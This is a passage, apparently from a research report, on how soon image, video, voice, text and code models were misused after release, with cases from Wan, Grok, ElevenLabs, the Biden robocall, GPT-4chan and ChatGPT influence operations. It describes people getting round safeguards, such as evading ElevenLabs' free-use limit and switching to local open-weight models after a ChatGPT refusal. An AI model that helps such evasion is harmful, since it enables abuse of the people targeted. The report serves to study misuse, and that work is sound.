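On Reddit, Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion had 45.5 percent of the sexual results, a larger share than Wan's. Wan's 94 percent share on Civitai reflects its general popularity there, since it had nearly as large a share of the ordinary videos. On Reddit, Wan's share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the ordinary ones, which is stronger evidence that it particularly attracted makers of sexual videos.

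None of this directly measures misuse, since a sexual video may show an invented or consenting person, and some are cartoons. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for abusive content, partly because searching for abusive material would raise legal and ethical problems. Search results are a rough measure even of popularity, since a post may mention a model without using it. The sites were mostly in English, and the study left out videos that people made by animating the output of an image generator.

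Cui and colleagues examined the abusive videos themselves and got a similar result. They treated all 8,203 videos on the 4chan board as abusive because more than 98 percent of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. Their detector attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 percent to HunyuanVideo, the next most common. The detector used five frames from each video and may have made errors, but this method avoids the assumption that Kamachee and colleagues had to make.

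Wan made private people easier targets than DreamBooth had. A user can give such a model a single photograph as the first frame and describe in writing what should happen next, without fine-tuning the model on the victim's face. Sixty percent of the 4chan videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 53 percent of the images.

Alibaba published its technical report on Wan in March 2025. That November, Kamachee and colleagues counted more sexual versions of Wan than of any other open video model on Civitai and its archive, so sexual content appeared within about eight months of the report. The first of the 4chan videos dates from late January 2026, so clear abuse appeared within about ten months. The real lag was probably much shorter, because users had already had time to make that many sexual versions before anyone counted them.

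Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content out of Wan's training data. It gave no details and did not answer the researchers' questions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the missing content back in. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of a staged release in the technical reports for any of the ten families.

### Grok

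The largest-scale misuse came from a hosted service, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can use on his social network, X. In late December 2025 users began asking its image-editing tool in large numbers to undress or sexualise people in photographs. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 3 million such images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

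The two figures are hard to reconcile, because three million images in 11 days averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above the peak Kamachee and colleagues describe. Either the hour on 8 January was not the busiest or the two counts used different definitions of a sexualised image. That term is also broader than non-consensual intimate imagery. Still, both counts imply a far higher rate than the 4chan board's 24,105 items in 41 days.

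Misuse of Grok began before the December surge. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites an article from the news site 404 Media, online by 20 November 2025, headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". When Kamachee and colleagues collected their data that month, Grok accounted for 12.7 percent of the discussion in their sample of sexual Reddit forums. Its share was larger in the ordinary forums, so it looked like less of a problem than Wan until the surge a few weeks later.

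Grok and DALL·E 2 were both hosted services, but OpenAI tried to keep sexual content out of DALL·E 2 at every stage, while xAI deliberately let Grok's video generator produce it.

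## How soon was voice cloning misused?

A cloned voice is harder to trace than a generated face. Anyone could examine the flaws in Katie Jones's portrait while the profile was online, but a phone call usually leaves no recording. When a recording does survive, the phone line has removed much of the detail that could identify the software. It is often harder to work out whether a caller used voice-cloning software, and which program, than to find the date of the call.

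### How software copies a voice

Many voice cloning systems have three parts. The speaker encoder, a network trained on recordings of many people, turns a short sample of speech into a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds, regardless of the words spoken. The synthesiser combines those numbers with a typed sentence to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch should be at each moment. The vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. Because the encoder has already learned how voices differ, the system doesn't need to be retrained for each new victim. Newer systems can work differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually turns it into speech that resembles the sample.

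Voice cloning systems need little recorded speech. Before them, a forger could splice together a person's recorded words, but that would probably take many hours of recordings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). In 2019 the start-up Lyrebird asked its users for at least a minute of speech. In January 2023 ElevenLabs advertised cloning from five seconds, although its website asked for more than a minute. OpenAI's Voice Engine used 15 seconds. Google's latest models need 30, according to Constantin's *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (2026). The advertised minimum has therefore not fallen steadily since 2023, and each company decides how close a copy has to be. Many people have posted more than 30 seconds of their own speech online.

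### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs opened its public test on 23 January 2023. At first, anyone could clone a voice for free without giving a name. Joseph Cox, who broke the story for Motherboard, found clips that 4chan users had posted six days later, on 29 January. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. In another, an imitation of the commentator Ben Shapiro made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Much of the other material was milder. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* mentions memes, erotica and the voices of video game characters, along with guides to finding sample audio and getting round the limit on free use.

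Cox's article came out on Monday 30 January. That day ElevenLabs tweeted that it had a "crazy weekend" and was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". The time to first misuse was therefore six days, and the reporting delay was one day. The Verge thought that ElevenLabs had opened general access only that weekend, which would cut the time to first misuse to about a day. But Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia* gives the same start date for the open test as the company, 23 January, so six days is the better figure.

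Cox wrote only that 4chan users "appear to have used" the product. His evidence was a post that contained many of the clips and a link to the ElevenLabs test. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) added that many posts named the company and that some users said it had banned them. ElevenLabs said it could trace any audio to the user who made it, but it gave no details of the cases it had found, so the link between any one clip and the product is circumstantial. The lag is more certain. The company had admitted to several cases of misuse by 30 January, so someone had misused the product within seven days of its release, even if every clip Cox heard came from another program.

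By 1 February ElevenLabs had announced that it would stop free users from cloning voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content and release a tool for detecting generated speech. It launched the detector on 20 June, almost five months after the clips (ElevenLabs, 2023). Charging for cloning made anonymous abuse harder on this service, but Lajka (2023) reported that free software could also clone voices. The Associated Press used one such program to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes.

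### The energy firm

The best-known voice fraud took place in March 2019, almost four years before ElevenLabs opened its test. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary within the hour. He recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and sent the money. The thieves called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed it, and later asked for a second payment. By then he had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number. He phoned his boss, and the impostor called again during their conversation.

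The Wall Street Journal reported the theft that August, about five months later, and called it an unusual case of criminals using artificial intelligence. The AI Incident Database lists it under a title that presents the use of AI as fact.

The evidence for that is thin, and almost all of it comes from the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes. The Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that nobody recorded the call and that the insurer did not know which software the thieves had used. The police investigation ended without a suspect. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, believed the thieves had used a commercial product. He tested one on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. His experiment showed that software could have made the call, but it did not rule out a human mimic.

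The remaining evidence is the victim's own impression of the voice, which carries some weight because he had spoken to his boss several times. But the caller had given him an hour to act, and Saurabh Shintre of the security company Symantec told the Post that people under this kind of stress stop questioning what they hear. Symantec knew of at least three thefts in which criminals had imitated executives' voices, but would not say whether this was one of them. Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a survey by a company that tracked faked media, found no concrete evidence that the audio in any of the reported cases was synthetic.

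Even if a machine did make the voice, we can't calculate a lag without knowing which program was used and when it was released. Real-Time Voice Cloning, a popular free program with the three-part design described above, came out in mid-2019, after the theft, so the lag from its release would be negative. Lyrebird was already on the market, but that is its only connection to the crime, so measuring the lag from its release would be circular, as with Katie Jones.

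A recording helps show whether a voice was cloned, but it may not settle the question. Vice reported on a later attempt, in 2020, in which criminals left a message imitating a chief executive. Dev Badlu of the security company NISOS examined the audio, found abrupt peaks and valleys and a completely silent background, and was sure it was fake. He also said it sounded as if someone had cut up every word and pasted the words back together, which fits manual splicing about as well as it fits a voice model.

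### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call, in a voice like President Joe Biden's, that discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary two days later. The call came 363 days after ElevenLabs opened its test. The reporting delay was very short, since the state attorney general's office sent Bloomberg News a copy the next day.

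Identifying the software took a few more days. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, report that Bloomberg ran the phone recording through ElevenLabs' own detector, which gave a 2 percent chance that the company's software had made it. Pindrop, a firm that sells protection against voice fraud, then removed the background noise and silence, split the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, named ElevenLabs on 25 January. When Bloomberg ran the cleaned copy through the same detector, it gave an 84 percent chance.

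The first detector result wrongly cleared ElevenLabs, the company whose tool was used to make the recording. Detectors are poor evidence on their own, and one specialist told PolitiFact that he could not recommend any of them for audio. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, later came forward and showed NBC News how he had made the recording with ElevenLabs. He said it took about 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. ElevenLabs also traced the audio to an account and suspended the account. Investigators of the energy firm fraud had no confession or account record, both of which are much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

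Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired Carpenter, admitted to organising the calls and said he meant them as a warning about the technology. Whatever his motive, the robocall counts as misuse rather than a proof of concept because he sent it to thousands of real voters who did not know it was a demonstration. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined him $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024).

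ElevenLabs had required a credit card for cloning since early 2023, which did not stop Carpenter but may have made him easier to trace. When he made the recording, the company still allowed clones of politicians if listeners could tell that they were parodies. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* sets a stricter policy, forbidding imitations of candidates and elected officials.

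Someone faked a politician's voice well before the 363 days had passed. By 11 February 2023, a doctored news report in which Biden appeared to attack transgender people had hundreds of thousands of views. It used footage broadcast on 25 January, so someone made it between 2 and 19 days after the ElevenLabs test began. Experts told the Associated Press that it came from the new generation of AI tools, but they did not firmly tie it to the ElevenLabs tool. Most Twitter users realised that Biden was unlikely to have said such things. The robocall was more serious because its audience had less reason to doubt it and might have stayed at home as a result.

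### Calls from a relative in trouble

In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, described a hypothetical version with a cloned voice. Recorded Future (2023), a company that monitors criminal forums, quoted a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that fraudsters "can use deepfakes and voice clones" in imposter scams. The warning shows that officials took the threat seriously by then, but not when the first case occurred.

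Dating a family-emergency scam that used a cloned voice would require a specific call and good evidence of which program made the voice, and these scams seldom leave either. The victim usually has only a memory of a frightening conversation. Criminals can also run the same scam without cloning, by having someone cry and mumble over a bad line. They were interested in imitating voices long before the current software existed. Recorded Future found forum posts about voice cloning from January 2015, which did not mention AI. Fraudsters may well have been slower than trolls to adopt the new tools, but we can't reliably estimate how much slower from family-emergency scams.

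### Open-weight voice models

Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download, on 25 August 2025. It can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. In a notice dated 5 September on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after discovering people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The log in a copy of the project that users put online, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), lists the removal under 4 September. The uses Microsoft objected to had therefore occurred within ten days of the release.

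VibeVoice's lag would be one of the shortest for an open-weight model, but Microsoft did not describe what it had found. Microsoft said the model was intended for research, so even an ordinary commercial advertisement would have been inconsistent with that intent. Microsoft seems unlikely to have removed the code over something so harmless, particularly as its notice linked the decision to responsible use of AI. VibeVoice is best treated as a probable case of misuse of an unknown kind, with an upper limit of ten days on the lag.

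The removal came too late to take the model out of circulation because users had backed it up by 4 September. Two days later, they announced that code for fine-tuning it was coming.

A clearer example involves TorToise, an older open model, but its date is less useful. On 26 July 2024 Elon Musk reposted a video that mixed real recordings of Vice-President Kamala Harris with an imitation of her voice. *VP Harris Deepfake Raises Election Integrity Questions* (Gupta, 2024) reports that Pindrop traced the imitation to TorToise. Pindrop could not tell whether the video's maker had run the model himself or used a commercial website built on it, and at least one site that offered Harris's voice seemed to use TorToise. The maker had labelled the video a parody, so whether this was misuse is debatable. Pindrop examined the video only because it had become famous, so other people may have misused TorToise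 long before.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022, around the time ElevenLabs was preparing its test, but did not let the public clone voices with it. The company used the model for products with fixed voices based on recordings of professional actors. In March 2024 it let a small group of partners create new voices. They had to get explicit consent from the original speakers and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a watermark and monitored how the partners used the model. One aim of this preview was to persuade banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

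The Decoder later reported that the audio abilities of GPT-4o, a model that handles speech as well as text, appeared to have replaced OpenAI's Voice Engine, and that developers still could not clone voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to a feature called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers. OpenAI has not said whether the feature uses any part of Voice Engine. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI released its newest speech model to developers and included custom voices (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

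| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who outside OpenAI could clone a voice |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Spoken conversation in ChatGPT, with fixed voices | Nobody |
| November 2023 | Six fixed voices for developers | Nobody |
| March 2024 | Preview of custom voices | A small group of partners |
| December 2025 | Custom Voices | Eligible customers |
| September 2026 | Custom voices for GPT-Live-1 | Customers who supply a consent recording |

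Any developer can now have OpenAI create an invented voice from a description. To copy a real voice, a customer must supply a sample and a recording of the speaker's consent, and OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide requires the speaker to read a set phrase aloud. Google also checks for consent before its latest models clone a voice.

There is no known misuse of the voices that OpenAI's partners made from March 2024 onward, so Voice Engine is a censored case. But OpenAI had chosen a few partners who had little reason to risk their access, and anyone who wanted to deceive people could already use ElevenLabs or a free program. The lack of known misuse is therefore weak evidence of how soon it would have appeared if OpenAI had opened Voice Engine to everyone.

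## How soon were text models misused?

Generated text gives investigators even less evidence than a cloned voice does. It has no equivalent of the smudged hair in a generated image or the silent background in a cloned recording, and a person could have written the same deceptive text without a model. Most of the cases below came to light because the person responsible made a mistake, announced what they had done, or used a hosted service whose operator could see what they typed.

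All of these cases involve language models, which are trained to estimate how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. To write, a model picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Larger models tend to stay coherent for longer. Developers describe a model's size by its number of weights, also called parameters.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff looked for signs of misuse between the two releases by monitoring websites and anonymous forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They also consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials,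 and sorted potential misusers into three tiers.

| Tier | What they might do with GPT-2 | What OpenAI saw in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People with little skill or money, who may be ideologues or merely curious | Prompt it to write offensive text | Talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May |
| Competent programmers | Build tools for spam or fake news | Bots for Reddit and Discord with legitimate uses, but no clearly malicious code |
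| Skilled, well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored hackers | Use it in long-term campaigns | Very little, because such groups are hard to observe |

The people who discussed misusing GPT-2 seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted much of these people's interest. Some later talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had started writing code to do this. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

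GPT-2 is therefore a censored case, with a lag of at least about nine months, but only for misuse that OpenAI could have seen. Monitoring public forums is more likely to reveal trolls than intelligence services or professional criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and OpenAI had few people to spare for tracking state-sponsored groups. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) makes the more general point that researchers can learn little about what others keep secret.

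Searching the web for generated text would not have helped much either. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the output of the largest GPT-2 model. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing. On a forum with a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000, the detector would flag 950 generated posts and 49,950 human ones, so GPT-2 would have written fewer than one in fifty of the flagged posts. OpenAI judged the detector too inaccurate to use alone.

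Still, the lack of visible misuse by amateurs is informative because they did not have to run the model themselves. Hagendorff lists several free websites that wrote text on request, including Talk to Transformer, which ran GPT-2. With face-swapping and fake nudes, abuse began within days or weeks of an easy-to-use application appearing. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-2 was of little use to trolls and spammers. Putting an actress's face into a video required special software, but anyone could already write an abusive comment, and someone still had to check GPT-2's output and discard the nonsense.

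The closest thing to a misuse of GPT-2 in 2019 was an experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate. In October he had GPT-2 write public comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and used a bot to submit them through the official website. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that he stopped at 1,001 comments, more than half of all those submitted, and then formally withdrew them. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the website blocked one of his internet addresses but not the others. Weiss also showed 26 comments to 108 people who had passed a test in spotting bot-written text. They told the generated comments from the human ones correctly 49 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

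Weiss's bot comments were a proof of concept. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he had worked on a campaign to expand Medicaid and had noticed how easily a bot could distort a consultation. He withdrew the comments so that officials would not mistake them for public opinion, whereas Steve Kramer sent the Biden robocall to real voters.

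A suspected real case came about six years later. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, describes 20,000 comments that a Southern California air quality agency received in 2025 opposing a rule to promote heat pumps. The agency doubted that they were authentic, partly because its executive director got an email thanking him for his opposition. But someone can send 20,000 form letters without a language model, and by 2025 much better models than GPT-2 were available. After mid-2020, the lack of known GPT-2 misuse mostly reflects people's move to better models.

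### GPT-3

Solaiman and colleagues had predicted that someone would eventually offer a public service for generating text in bulk and that unskilled people would then misuse it, but they could not say when. OpenAI itself opened such a service on 11 June 2020 with GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Developers had to apply for access, but those approved could build apps for the public.

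One of these apps was Philosopher AI, which answered users' questions with short essays. That autumn, a Reddit user called thegentlemetre began posting answers about once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members. The writer Philip Winston thought the posts read like GPT-3 output. Another user recognised the style of Philosopher AI and found what looked like its name, "Phil. AI", left in one of the posts. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the text had come from his app and blocked the bot.

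The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), published on 7 October, reported that the bot's account had been active for just over a week. It must have started around the end of September, about 110 days after GPT-3's release, and was reported little more than a week later. Nobody knows who ran the account or why. Many of its posts were harmless, such as a story about people living in elevator shafts. But it also answered a question meant for people who had once been suicidal, claiming that its parents' support had kept it alive. That post got 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. Cuthbertson (2020), in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, found that other posts had received hundreds of upvotes. The operator seems to have gained nothing, but deceiving vulnerable people fits the definition of misuse.

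The account was noticed because it posted once a minute. An operator posting twice a day could have continued unnoticed for months, so the 110 days are best treated as an upper limit on the time from release to first misuse.

The date of first misuse is less certain for AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what they want to do and a language model continues the story. Its paid version was running on GPT-3 by 19 August 2020, when a commenter in *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, recommended it as a way to try the model for $10 a month. In April 2021 OpenAI used a new monitoring system and found that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children. It told the game's maker, Latitude, to stop this. Latitude introduced a filter at the end of the month, and players complained that it blocked innocent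 stories and that staff might read their private ones.

That was about ten and a half months after GPT-3's release. The abuse probably began much earlier, since OpenAI found it as soon as the company had a way to look. Whether it counts as misuse here is debatable, because the children were fictional and most of the stories were private. The case is clearer evidence of reporting delays. Outsiders could not normally see what players typed in private, although a security researcher read some of their stories in April 2021 by exploiting a flaw in the game's software. The two companies apparently went months without noticing the abuse.

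### GPT-J and LLaMA

In June 2021, EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. About a year later, in early June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, revealed that he had fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He called the model GPT-4chan and ran it on the same board, where it made more than 15,000 posts.

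Kilcher called this a prank. It counts as misuse for the same reason as Kramer's robocall, because he sent abusive text to people who did not know a machine had written it. The marginal risk was small, because the board's members were already writing such things themselves. Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which soon disabled downloads, but other people already had copies.

The reporting delay was short because Kilcher wanted an audience. The lag of about a year between release and misuse is much less reliable, because earlier misuse could have gone unnoticed. Users ran GPT-J on their own computers, where EleutherAI could not see them, and someone who used it for spam in 2021 would have had no reason to publicize it.

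On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Seven days later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. Hobbyists soon ran the smallest version on laptops, and researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta tried to get copies taken down. In June two US senators wrote to the company warning of spam, fraud and harassment. The next month Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

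The first misuse of the leaked LLaMA files has no known exact date, although the leak itself does. The files appeared on the forum whose users had made celebrity pornography with leaked Stable Diffusion weights the previous summer, so someone there probably misused LLaMA within weeks. Such misuse is harder to detect in text than in images, because a hateful post written with LLaMA looks like any other hateful post, while a fake nude of a famous actress is obviously the work of a program.

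There is better evidence for a later model in the family, Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who were working on a tool to monitor social media. According to their sales pitches, the tool would look for calls to join human rights protests in the West and report them to the Chinese authorities. One of the users asked ChatGPT to fix the tool's code, which most often named Llama 3.1 as the model that would do the analysis. The time to first report was therefore about seven months. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had ever run the tool, so this is a probable misuse at best. OpenAI would probably never have learned which model the tool used if the programmer had not needed help with the code.

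### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot based on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. Five days later Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it. Users were posting large numbers of these answers, many of which looked convincing but were wrong. Some of these users probably meant to help, so the ban is better evidence of how quickly generated text spread than of deliberate deception.

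Money was a clearer motive at Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that pays its writers. It closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, 82 days after ChatGPT's release, after its editor banned hundreds of people that month, mostly for submitting machine-written stories. In July, Yang and Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted text from ChatGPT and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency websites. They found the network because its operators had accidentally posted some of ChatGPT's refusals, which contained phrases such as "as an AI language model".

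Documented fraud took much longer to appear. In February 2025, 27 months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, the company best placed to find such cases, first published an account of a scam network that it had removed from the service. That network was new, according to information from Meta, so the delay does not show how long fraudsters waited to use ChatGPT.

The scams were old ones that ChatGPT made easier to run in a foreign language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to Telegram. Human workers there used ChatGPT to write affectionate messages and to translate between Indonesian-speaking staff and Chinese-speaking supervisors. They then asked for larger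 and larger payments, and blocked the man once he had no more money to give. Based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, OpenAI estimated that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not check this.

In another scheme, people used ChatGPT to invent job applicants, write their references and answer interview questions. Once hired, they used it to do the work and to make up excuses for avoiding video calls. The scheme resembled ones that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea.

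### Influence operations

People expected language models to be useful for propaganda well before anyone confirmed a case. On 30 May 2024 OpenAI announced that in the previous three months it had stopped five influence operations using its models. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and an Israeli company ran the fifth. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes them generating comments, translating articles, inventing names and biographies for fake accounts, and debugging code. Some posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, as the cryptocurrency spammers had.

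The announcement came 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, almost four years after GPT-3 and more than five years after the first version of GPT-2. These intervals are upper limits, and the actual delays before misuse were probably much shorter. OpenAI only began publishing reports on such threats in February 2024, and it found five operations almost at once. This suggests propagandists had already been using its models for some time, and that the date of the first report mainly reflects when the company began publishing its findings.

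Later cases give a better idea of the reporting delay. An operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, set up its fake news pages on Facebook in mid-October 2025, and OpenAI described it in February 2026, about four months later. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the earliest known article from an Iranian operation appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI exposed the operation, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT for that article.

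OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 2 operations post on several platforms without attracting a real audience, category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 operations get their material into mainstream media.

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The first five | 2 or lower |
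| October 2024 | "Stop News", probably Russian | 3 |
| February 2026 | Defence of Rudnev in Argentina | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Pro-Russian articles in African news outlets | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Posts for Rybar, a Russian network | High 3 |
| June 2026 | Chinese campaign against American data centres | 1 |
| August 2026 | Russian promotion of a supposed think tank in Israel | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under fake names | 4 |
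| October 2026 | Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

OpenAI had not rated a campaign 5 before. Two campaigns from February had already reached the bottom of category 4, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) presents the two October cases as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported.

These ratings apply to whole campaigns, so the rise since 2024 is weak evidence that language models made propaganda more effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, the October report, describes a Russian group that ran a research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for its superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It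 also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Its best-known success was a fake email telling schools in Lima to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. The story reached the press in Peru and Poland, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to it. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their claims of impact at face value.

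The Rybar case helps separate the effect of a tweet's text from that of the account posting it. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. The writing is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same model wrote both tweets at the same time. The account that posted the most popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, while the one that posted the least popular had 827.

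Operations also reached more people by getting articles into real news outlets, and some may have paid for the placement. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI described Spanish-language articles attacking the United States that a user, probably Chinese, had written with ChatGPT and placed on news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. One article was labeled "sponsored", and the user had asked ChatGPT to translate what looked like a newspaper's receipts.

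An operation's reach is hard to judge even with full access to the accounts. OpenAI put Stop News in category 3 in 2024, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI (2025) looked again, the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the press had covered them.

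Operators have also begun to combine models from different companies, which makes it harder to say which model they misused first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Stop News using ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. OpenAI also linked an operation it had removed in 2024 to one that Anthropic later found using Anthropic's models. The person behind the African articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

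A Chinese case in the February 2026 report shows that a refusal by one model may achieve little. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms from late October, in posts that hardly anyone had read. The user's other reports mentioned running DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, on the operators' own machines. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and OpenAI learned that it had gone ahead only because the user asked ChatGPT to polish the status report.

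## How soon were code models used in cyberattacks?

Attackers can use a language model in two ways. It can write or correct a program that a person then uses in an attack. It can also carry out much of the attack itself if it runs inside an agent, which lets it enter commands on the victim's network, read the results and choose the next step. Criminals were sharing code made with OpenAI's models about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The first well-documented attacks by agents came more than two and a half years later.

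### Codex, Copilot and ChatGPT

Code models were available well before ChatGPT. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, opened a test of Copilot on 29 June 2021. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. On 10 August, OpenAI began letting selected developers use Codex directly.

It is uncertain whether criminals used Codex or Copilot before ChatGPT came out. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), a security company's study of several criminal forums, describes posts from December 2022 as "first instances" of cybercriminals making malicious tools with OpenAI's technology. The company apparently knew of no earlier case involving Codex. But a skilled criminal who let Copilot finish a few lines of a malicious program had no reason to mention it, and the finished program would look like any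 other. If the December posts were the first, Codex went about 16 months without such misuse. One possible reason is that Copilot was most useful to people who could already program, whereas anyone could ask ChatGPT for a whole program in plain English.

Check Point Research found three relevant posts from the month after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Date of post | What the poster shared | Days after ChatGPT's release |
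|---|---|---|
| 21 December | A script that encrypts and decrypts files | 21 |
| 29 December | A program that collects documents from a computer and sends them elsewhere | 29 |
| 31 December | Part of a payment system for an illegal online market | 31 |

The report came out on 6 January 2023, 37 days after ChatGPT's release and 16 days after the first post.

The first poster, who called himself USDoD, said he had never written a script before. Another forum member thought the code looked like OpenAI's, and USDoD agreed that OpenAI had helped him finish it. He did not mention ChatGPT in the reply that Check Point Research quotes, and OpenAI also offered Codex and other models at the time. His post could therefore be a late misuse of Codex rather than an early misuse of ChatGPT. The title of the 29 December thread named ChatGPT, so 29 days is the safer figure.

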